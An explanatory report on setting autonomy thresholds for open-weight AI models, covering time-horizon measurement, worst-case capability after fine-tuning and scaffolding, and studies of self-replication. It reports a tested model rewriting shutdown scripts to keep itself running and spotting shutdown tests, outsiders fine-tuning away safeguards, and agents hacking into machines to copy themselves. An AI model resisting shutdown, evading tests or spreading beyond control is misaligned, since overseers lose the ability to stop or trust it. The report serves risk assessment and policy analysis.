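# Open-weight AI models and worst-case tests of autonomy

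## What is an autonomy threshold, and what can it be set on?

An autonomy threshold is a level of independent action at which a law or company policy imposes duties or limits on an AI system. Below that level, a developer may release the system much as it would other software. Above it, the developer may have to run safety tests, obtain a licence, restrict access or stop. Several laws and company frameworks already contain thresholds of this general kind. Applying them requires establishing how independently a system can act, which is harder when the developer publishes the system for anyone to modify.

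### Basic terms

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist mostly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. The developer trains a network by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish open-weight models from traditional open-source software, because companies that publish weights often withhold the training data and the full code. They add that a developer cannot recall published weights, since people may already have copied and shared them.

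Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further, either on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards the model's better attempts. Scaffolding, which some writers call a "harness", is software that surrounds the model and leaves its weights unchanged. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Scaffolding connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, stores notes for it, and feeds the result of each action back in. The model then works in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A model running in such a loop is an AI agent.

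Elicitation is a tester's effort to draw out everything a model can do, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts and sometimes fine-tuning. A tester who does this carelessly will underestimate the model's abilities.

### Why anyone wants a limit on autonomy

An AI agent can act on a bad decision and take hundreds more actions before anyone checks, whereas a person decides whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice. Much of the concern about this is called "loss of control", meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the main accounts of how this could happen. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argue that deception, programming skill and long-term planning would help a system with the wrong goals evade its overseers. Ajeya Cotra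 argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably produce such a system unless developers took specific countermeasures.

Some writers conclude that developers should build tools rather than independent agents. Bengio's "Scientist AI" is one such design. Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, makes the most explicit regulatory proposal of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reinterprets the letters of AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", as three separate properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). He thinks the acute danger lies in systems that have all three at a high level. He would still allow self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, protein-folding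 programs, which are highly intelligent but even narrower, and general systems that do little more than answer questions.

His proposal relies on liability and licensing. Anyone who builds or operates a system high in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would answer for harm without proof of fault. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by satisfying an agency or an accredited auditor that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. For a system high in two of the properties, the developer would have to register with a national authority before training. Before release, it would have to undergo independent audits and present a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. For a system high in all three, the developer would need the authority's approval before training. He would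 also cap computing power at 10^27 arithmetic operations for training and 10^20 per second for running a model, limits that nobody could exceed without international agreement.

If a model already performs at expert level over a broad range of tasks, only the finding on autonomy decides which regime its developer faces under these rules. That finding also has to come early, because approval before training requires a forecast of what the finished model will be able to do.

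Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy covers a system that can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant oversight, and also one that "can easily be made to" do so. A system counts as passive only if it stays that way "even under modest modification". The definitions therefore cover what other people could turn a product into, as well as the product as sold. Aguirre rejects any exemption for open-weight models and wants assessors to assume that people will remove whatever guardrails they can.

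Aguirre puts no figure on "easily" or "modest", and his own examples show why one would help. He lists GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as lacking strong autonomy, but notes elsewhere in the essay that people can make language models into agents with a software wrapper. Both can be true only if a wrapper let GPT-4 act, but not reliably for long. By his arithmetic, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task, in which every step must succeed, only about half the time. At 90% per step, it will succeed about 12% of the time. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. If so, his definition would cover nearly every powerful open-weight model, whatever its maker intended.

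### Capability, propensity and deployed configuration

In ordinary use, the word "autonomy" covers three things, and a rule-maker can set a threshold on any of them. Capability is what someone can get a model to do if they try. Propensity is what a model tends to do by default, including habits its developer instilled, such as refusing some requests or asking permission. The deployed configuration is the model together with the prompts, tools, permissions and monitoring it actually runs with.

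Aguirre's wording refers to capability, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a property of the deployed configuration. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without user involvement, and they grade it by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that this is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and user's request the same and vary only who plans and who must be consulted. At the operator level, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. At the consultant level, the agent plans and carries out the work and asks the user for feedback. By this definition, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, and a weak agent that does arithmetic in the background without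 supervision has high autonomy.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks. Regulators have begun to separate the two. Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes developers examine propensities and affordances (what a model's set-up lets it do) as well as capabilities.

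The answers can differ widely. Suppose a law requires a licence for any AI system that can do four hours of a skilled programmer's work without human intervention. A company has a coding model that can run for hours and, with good scaffolding, completes half of the tasks that would take a programmer six hours. The company has trained the model to stop and ask whenever instructions are ambiguous or an action would be hard to undo. Customers use it in a code editor that pauses after ten steps (single actions such as editing a file) and waits for the user to click.

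A tester who examines capability removes the ten-step limit, supplies the best tools available, and instructs the model to make its own decisions. The model works for six hours, so the company needs a licence. A tester who examines propensity also removes the limit but gives the model ordinary instructions, and finds that on most long jobs it stops to ask a question well before the four-hour threshold. On that evidence the company needs no licence, though this depends on whether the law treats a pause that ends with "yes, go ahead" as someone stepping in. A tester who examines the deployed configuration buys the editor, counts ten steps, and reaches the same conclusion more quickly. The count can mislead, because one of those steps could start a program that runs all night.

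The verdicts also change for different reasons. If the company raises the limit to 500 steps in a software update, the deployed configuration crosses the threshold while the model's capability stays the same. If the company retrains the model to ask fewer questions, its propensity changes. If a hobbyist writes better scaffolding, testers will measure a higher capability in the same weights, so a capability finding always depends on how hard someone tried to elicit the capability, even when that effort is unstated.

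### How testers put a number on autonomy

The best-known score is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR describes the procedure on a web page with its current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of self-contained tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then has the AI model attempt each task six times in a scaffold, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

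The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so one can write it as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a skilled person needs, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the decline. Setting t equal to h gives one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which works out at h × (1/4)^(1/b). With b equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two; with a gentler slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon falls to about 48 minutes. A rule-maker who writes "eight hours" into a law without naming the success rate has left most of the question open.

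The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty in human working time, and the agent itself usually finishes several times faster. A thousand one-hour problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human benchmark is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, which makes the horizon somewhat longer than it would be if the benchmark were an experienced employee.

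Subject matter makes a larger difference. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than for the software and research tasks in the original paper. METR also warns against reading much into whether a model lands just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best. A legal threshold set in hours would need to specify the type of task and include a margin around the line.

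When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Much of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. After an expansion in January, the suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Once a model succeeds at most of them, few tasks remain to show where its success rate falls to one half, and the curve has to be extrapolated beyond the data. In March, METR (2026) also estimated that correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, and could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. METR can therefore use its suite to check a threshold of four hours, but not, at present, one of a working week.

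In terms of the coding example, the time horizon is a capability score. Nobody answers questions during a run, so a model that stops to ask will tend to fail the task unless the testers correct the habit. METR tunes the scaffold on a small practice set to remove spurious failures, but it does not describe any further training of the model. Its figures therefore measure what the model could do in a scaffold METR chose, and a more determined tester might get better results.

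Usage data can differ widely from such a score. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. METR's estimate measures task difficulty and Anthropic's figures measure running time, so their ratio is meaningless. The trend is better evidence for Anthropic's view that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. The longest stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and the growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out.

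Part of the difference comes from the model's propensities and the product's configuration. Anthropic trains the model to ask clarifying questions, and the model asks them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn this requirement off. New users do so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry accordingly rates the product's autonomy from level 1 to level 4, depending on its settings.

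Anthropic keeps some control over the model because it has not published the weights. It can change the defaults, retrain the model or close an account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the scaffolding, permissions and step limit, and can train the model further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats harmful fine-tuning by outsiders as part of any worst-case assessment of such a model, but lists the method for estimating that worst case as unsettled. Which of capability, propensity and deployed configuration can a threshold still be set on once the weights are public?

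## Why does publishing the weights change what a threshold can measure?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a threshold on propensity or on the deployed configuration still measures something, but only in the copy that the developer shipped. The argument for measuring capability instead has five steps:

1. Whoever runs a downloaded model chooses its scaffolding.
2. Whoever holds the weights can change the model's propensities by fine-tuning it.
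3. The developer cannot take the weights back, and cannot see what people do with them.
4. A limit on propensity or on the deployed configuration therefore binds only the version the developer shipped.
5. A rule that makes the developer answer for the model's autonomy must therefore look at what other people can make the weights do.

The claims about scaffolding, fine-tuning and release are factual, while the other two are inferences that someone could dispute even if they accepted all the facts.

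### The steps one at a time

Publishing the weights gives users complete control of the scaffolding. A developer can publish filters and monitors along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially disable them. Users can also avoid the ten-step pause in the coding example by running the weights in a different program, because the pause is part of the company's editor. Experiments are needed to measure how much autonomy a better scaffold adds.

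Outsiders can also remove safeguards much more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. These safeguards mostly make a model refuse harmful requests, and a habit of stopping to ask permission may or may not be as easy to remove.

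Publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can do about faults found later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August and that was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies on other people's machines.

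Anyone can modify a model once its weights are published, so a test of the original version holds only while people run that version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, criticises developers of earlier open-weight models for reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts, because a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) better than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it scores.

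Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with and without added guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the work from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, but had no say in the findings. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without the guardrails and 12% with them. The lower figure applies to a guarded service and is little guide to how a copy on somebody's own server would behave. Both figures need caution because the model frequently recognised shutdown tests as tests. The 40% figure is not an upper limit either, since Concordia AI tested a hosted copy through an API and so did not alter the weights.

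Few developers evaluate anything beyond the version they release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, using four evaluation approaches they had proposed as suited to open weights. One family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

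The easiest step to dispute is the one that places a duty on the developer. The law does not usually hold a carmaker responsible for what a mechanic does to an engine, although a mechanic modifies cars one at a time, while a person who modifies a model can publish the result for everybody to download. A critic could also accept that the shipped version is a poor guide to what modified copies can do, but put the duty on the people who host or run those copies. The step also assumes that a rule should be based on what somebody could do with the model. Many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, so the argument depends on how much harm a motivated minority could do.

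### Which controls survive release

A developer that hosts its own model can update its safety filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the system down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.AI, the company that makes the GLM models, adds identity checks on customers. All these controls require users to reach the model through the developer.

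| Control | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, usage limits, account bans | The developer decides who may use the model and can cut anyone off | Lost; anyone with a copy can run it or pass it on |
| Filters on requests and answers | They run on every exchange | Optional; the developer can publish them, and users can leave them out |
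| Prompts, tools, permissions, step limits | The developer sets them, or sets the range customers can choose from | They become suggestions |
| Monitoring | The developer can search its logs for abuse | Lost, except for any copy the developer still hosts |
| Rollback, patches, shutdown | They take effect for everyone at once | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies go on working |
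| Safety training | It stays in place, though customers may weaken it if the developer sells fine-tuning | It goes out with the weights and lasts until someone trains it away |
| Leaving hazardous text out of the training data | The model lacks the knowledge | The model still lacks it, until someone supplies it |

Tse and colleagues consider leaving hazardous text out of the training data among the most durable of these safeguards, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. It helps less with autonomy. Developers have used it mainly to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of models, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the method works for dangerous abilities closely tied to useful ones. Customers want a coding agent that can plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, so a developer could hardly leave those abilities out.

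A developer can also postpone the loss of control by releasing a model in stages, which gives it time to find faults while it can still correct them for everyone. With GLM-5.3, in August 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. The licence requires a safety review from providers with more than $10 billion in revenue, according to *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka. In November Z.AI launched GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers only and promised to publish the weights once it had finished strengthening the model's safety, without giving a date. Xataka notes that the delay also makes people pay for access.

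People want open weights largely because the developer lacks these controls. Zhang cites five properties that Sayash Kapoor and co-authors identified in 2024: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or to monitor use. Xataka reports that the payments company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on Revolut's own servers. No supplier can switch that system off or change its behaviour overnight. This is convenient for Revolut, but it leaves a regulator little to enforce against Z.AI.

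### Worst-case capability as a formula

Let S(m, s) be the score, in hours of time horizon, of a version m of the model running in a scaffold s. Worst-case capability is then

W(B, t) = max S(m, s)

where the maximum runs over every version m that someone could make from the released weights at a cost of at most B, and over every scaffold s available at time t. B is the adversary budget: the money, computing power, data and skill that the test assumes an outsider has. The released configuration is one point in this set, namely the unmodified weights, which cost nothing to make, in the developer's own scaffold. W therefore cannot be lower than the released score. Testers who measure only the released configuration have found a floor for the worst case.

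W cannot fall as t increases, because it is a maximum over the available options, and people publish new scaffolds while the old ones remain available. The developer of a hosted product, by contrast, can lower its autonomy at any time by tightening the step limit. The claim that W cannot fall assumes that B keeps its purchasing power, so it is safer to state the computing part of B in arithmetic operations than in dollars. A tester's estimate of W can fall when the tester corrects a mistake, even though W has not changed.

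Modifications also become cheaper once somebody shares them. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups: ordinary users, who use off-the-shelf tools; skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine; professional teams, who can do full fine-tuning and build agents; and well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing power are comparable to the model developer's. They argue that the interaction between the groups matters more than any one of them. A professional team can remove the safeguards and re-release the model, which ordinary users can then download. B should therefore reflect the best-funded group likely to publish its work, even if the typical user could never afford the training.

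The budget B still needs an upper limit, or the measure stops distinguishing between models. If B covers the cost of training the best model that anyone knows how to build, one permitted modification is to discard the released weights and train new ones from scratch. Every release then has the same worst case, however weak it is, and so does a file of random numbers. The definition must also exclude swapping in a different model, because downloading a better one may cost almost nothing. Retraining is harder to exclude by definition, because there is no sharp line between it and a long course of fine-tuning, so the limit on B has to rule it out.

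Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but who cannot train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. They tested biology and cybersecurity with these resources. They left out self-improvement, the risk category in OpenAI's safety framework closest to autonomy, because they judged gpt-oss far from the level of concern and thought modest further fine-tuning unlikely to raise its agentic abilities much. If that holds for other models, most of the gap between the released score and W comes from scaffolding, and fine-tuning matters mainly because it removes restraint.

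The choice of B can decide the result, and a developer that chose it after testing could pick the largest budget at which its model still passes. Zhang argues that developers usually leave their assumptions about adversaries implicit or state them inconsistently, and wants them to fix those assumptions before testing, as medical researchers do when they register an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang would describe an adversary by its technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money, and how long it can keep going. B reduces all six to a single number. B is also a forecast, because after release outsiders choose how long to train the model, and the developer can no longer change its defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, traces some of those defences' failures to this asymmetry.

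### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a law sets a threshold of 8 hours, and a developer releases a model that scores 3 hours in the developer's own scaffold. A better scaffold multiplies the score by 1.5, to 4.5 hours. Fine-tuning within the budget multiplies it by another 1.5, to 6.75 hours. Over the following year, outsiders improve their scaffolds and training methods, which multiplies the score by a further 1.3, to about 8.8 hours.

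This model passes a test of its released configuration with 5 hours to spare. It also passes a worst-case test on the day of release, at 6.75 hours. It fails only if the testers allow for a year of progress. If that progress comes at a steady rate, the model crosses the threshold after about eight months, although nobody has changed the original weights. A law that names a budget without a date would leave the developer unsure whether it had complied.

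Multiplying the gains assumes that they are independent, but they may overlap. Fine-tuning might teach the model to keep notes and check its work, which the better scaffold already made it do. If fine-tuning multiplies the score by only 1.2 on top of the better scaffold's gain, the score after a year is about 7 hours, which is below the threshold. Even the original result of 8.8 hours is only about 10% above the threshold, and METR warns against reading much into a difference of that size.

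A rule-maker could also work backwards and set a limit on the score as released. The three factors multiply to about 2.9, and 8 hours divided by 2.9 is about 2.7 hours, so a limit of 2.7 hours would catch the same model. This version would take much less work to apply because testers would not have to fine-tune anything, but it assumes that outsiders can raise every model's score by the same factor.

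### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is the closest published statement of this reasoning, and it has elements of both versions. They write that an assessor can judge a proprietary model as the provider intends to run it, with its system prompts, refusal training and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, the assessor should look at what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning, which they call the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. They also hold that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower as-released capability than a proprietary one, but they don't say how much lower. A rule that applied a reduced threshold to a worst-case score could count the gain from fine-tuning twice.

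Tse and colleagues give two reasons for the lower threshold. People run open weights in many settings, some with no oversight, so the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops. A release also exposes the model to all four groups of users at once, with no way to admit some and exclude others. They weigh these reasons against what they call societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Open weights can increase resilience by giving defenders tools they can adapt, and Tse and colleagues think thresholds might rise over time as outside researchers find and fix problems. On their account, the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, which is difficult to apply to weights that people in every country can download on the same day.

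The budget is also loosely defined. If an outsider had a developer's money, data and computing power, they could train a comparable model from scratch, and the upper envelope would be the same for every release. Tse and colleagues avoid this by limiting the outsider to fine-tuning, but they do not say how much is allowed.

Their reasoning also concerns misuse more than autonomy. They leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does, though they say they will add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they adopt from an earlier framework do include loss of control. Applying the argument to autonomy requires a reason for someone to make a model more independent, and convenience is a more likely reason than malice. Experienced users of Claude Code often turn off its approval prompts. Someone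 who downloads an agent and finds its questions tiresome has a similar reason to remove them, and the developer will never know. Such a user will probably change a setting or install a different scaffold rather than spend a million dollars on reinforcement learning. A small B is therefore the realistic assumption for accidents of this kind, unless a better-funded team trains and publishes a more independent version.

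## How much autonomy can outsiders add with scaffolding alone?

Many agent programs are free, so someone who downloads a model can often give it a new scaffold without spending anything. The worst-case figure should therefore include any autonomy that a scaffold adds, even when the adversary has almost no budget. Researchers who changed only a model's scaffold have found differences ranging from nothing measurable to about 80 percentage points.

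### How a scaffold turns answers into actions

A language model on its own can explain how to repair a program but cannot open the file. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple scaffold, software that lets a model act on a computer. At each step, the scaffold prompts the model to write down how it understands the situation, what is missing, what it has learned, a plan for the next three steps, and one action. The action can be a command to the computer, a request to read a message from a background program, or a declaration that the task is finished. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the computer's reply to the conversation, and prompts the model again.

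The loop lets the model plan with information it did not have at the start. In one run that Pan and colleagues logged, a model began with a vague three-item plan and filled in the details over 32 steps as it explored the files on the machine.

The model's memory also depends on the scaffold. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and it keeps nothing between steps unless the scaffold shows it the earlier text again. On a long job, this text outgrows the window. A crude scaffold drops the oldest part. A better one has the model summarise what has happened so far (compaction) or saves notes in a file that the model can reopen.

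Retries matter because small error rates compound. The model in Aguirre's example gets each step right 90% of the time and completes about 12% of 20-step tasks. Suppose a scaffold lets it check each step and try once more after a failure. If it detects every failure, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes about 82% of the tasks. If it detects only half of its failures, the figures are 94.5% and about 32%. This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first and that a failure does no lasting damage. Retries suit programming because the computer reports many errors immediately. They help less with a badly judged email, which produces no error message and can't be unsent.

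### Changing the scaffold and nothing else

The largest measured effects involve memory and come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

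OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since measured a similar effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The best score was 99.9% in a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting the record. Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the "low" setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard scaffold and 98.0% in the one with OpenAI's features. At the "max" setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%, and the run with OpenAI's features cost about a third less.

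Astra is a closed model, so OpenAI decides whether customers can carry its reasoning from one step to the next, which is the feature that made the difference for Astra. Someone who runs an open-weight model generates the reasoning on their own machine and can keep all of it with suitable software.

Scores differ less between scaffolds when every scaffold has a workable memory. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five closed models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Each model attempted each question up to three times in each of three scaffolds: a simple loop, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a version that writes a full plan before acting. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was only 4 to 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, it reached 14 points on the harder questions,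 or 28 points after Starace removed runs spoiled by a software defect.

Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The simple loop did worse than the other two scaffolds, but the reason is harder to identify because the loop also had a different web tool and no text editor. The gap still matters for estimating what an outsider could add, because tools are part of a scaffold.

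Percentage points do not translate directly into hours of autonomy. METR's curve, rearranged, gives

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

so for tasks of one length, the ratio between two horizons is

h₂ / h₁ = (odds₂ / odds₁)^(1/b)

where the odds are p / (1 − p). Starace cites a 2025 result from Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. The odds rise by a factor of 3.3. With b equal to 1, the horizon would also rise by a factor of 3.3, and with the gentler slope of 0.6 it would rise by about 7.5. The problems were not all the same length, and elicitation covers more than scaffolding, so these are rough figures. They still suggest that a gap of 30 points could mean several times as much autonomy.

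METR looked for such a gain in its time-horizon tests and did not find one. Many people had suspected that its plain scaffolds understated what the models could do, because companies have put so much work into commercial coding agents. METR (2026) therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them, and carries out the best.

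To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and the horizon barely changed.

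Both commercial products are designed for use with a person nearby. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code realised at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR thinks that better prompting could moderately improve the results. It also thinks that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better, but doubts that the improvement would be more than twofold.

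All four scaffolds METR compared already had a loop, tools and a usable memory, whereas the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold lacked a good memory. How much an outsider can add therefore depends largely on how good the developer's own scaffold was. Outsiders may be able to multiply a low score that a developer got with a poor scaffold, but they have less to gain if the developer used a good one. All of these comparisons used closed models, so they support the argument about open weights only by analogy, although the mechanism doesn't depend on who holds the weights.

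### Open-weight models that copied themselves

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have tested whether open-weight models can copy themselves. This ability matters for loss of control because an AI system that can copy itself to other machines is harder to shut down, since someone has to find and stop every copy. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues put two models in a scaffold and told each to replicate itself on the local device. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy of the model and its scaffold was running at the end. The 2025 follow-up gave 32 models a harder task, in which the agent had to use credentials supplied by the researchers to obtain a second computing environment and install missing software there. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials.

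In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) point out that such work gave the agent access to the target machine from the start. Their own agents had to break into the target machine before copying themselves to it. The researchers used general-purpose scaffolds that anyone can download, did not adapt them to the task, and did no fine-tuning.

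| Study | What the agent had to do | Open-weight model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Copy itself on a local device | Qwen2.5 72B | 9 of 10 |
| | | Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 10 |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Copy itself to a second environment, with credentials supplied | Qwen2.5 32B | 7 of 10 |
| | | Mistral Large (November 2024) | 7 of 10 |
| | | Qwen2.5 14B | 3 of 10 |
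| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Break into a second machine and copy itself there | Qwen3.6 27B | 16 of 48 |
| | | Qwen3.5 122B | 9 of 47 |
| | | Qwen3.6 35B | 4 of 31 |
| | | Qwen3.5 35B | 0 of 25 |

The Palisade figures leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5 122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it completed the task in about 7% of all runs. Nobody had trained the model to stop refusing, and Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent.

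All three set-ups were much easier than the real world. The Fudan agents had hardware, permission and a folder containing everything they needed to copy, and nobody was trying to stop them. A modest increase in difficulty lowered Qwen2.5 72B's score from nine successes in ten trials in 2024 to at most seven in 2025, when no model managed more than seven. The machines in the Palisade tests each had one easy flaw and no defensive software, and the researchers told the agent where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable, and equipped with the graphics processors a large model needs.

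In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues review the evidence up to mid-2025 and rate autonomous replication as "speculative". They count the 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously, and RepliBench as evidence against it. RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, tested the necessary skills separately and suggested that models still fell short. Neither study showed an agent sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. The review predates the Palisade experiments, in which models also broke into the machines they copied themselves to, and the copies made further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6 27B spread to three more machines in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help.

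Without a scaffold, every model would score zero, because text alone cannot copy a file. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, stronger models could do only some of the necessary steps. Pan and colleagues at Fudan argue that those companies had not drawn out everything their models could do. The Fudan experiments cannot settle this, because the team did not run the companies' models in its own scaffold, or the models it tested in the companies' scaffolds. The tasks also differed, and an easier task would also make weaker models appear to do better than stronger ones.

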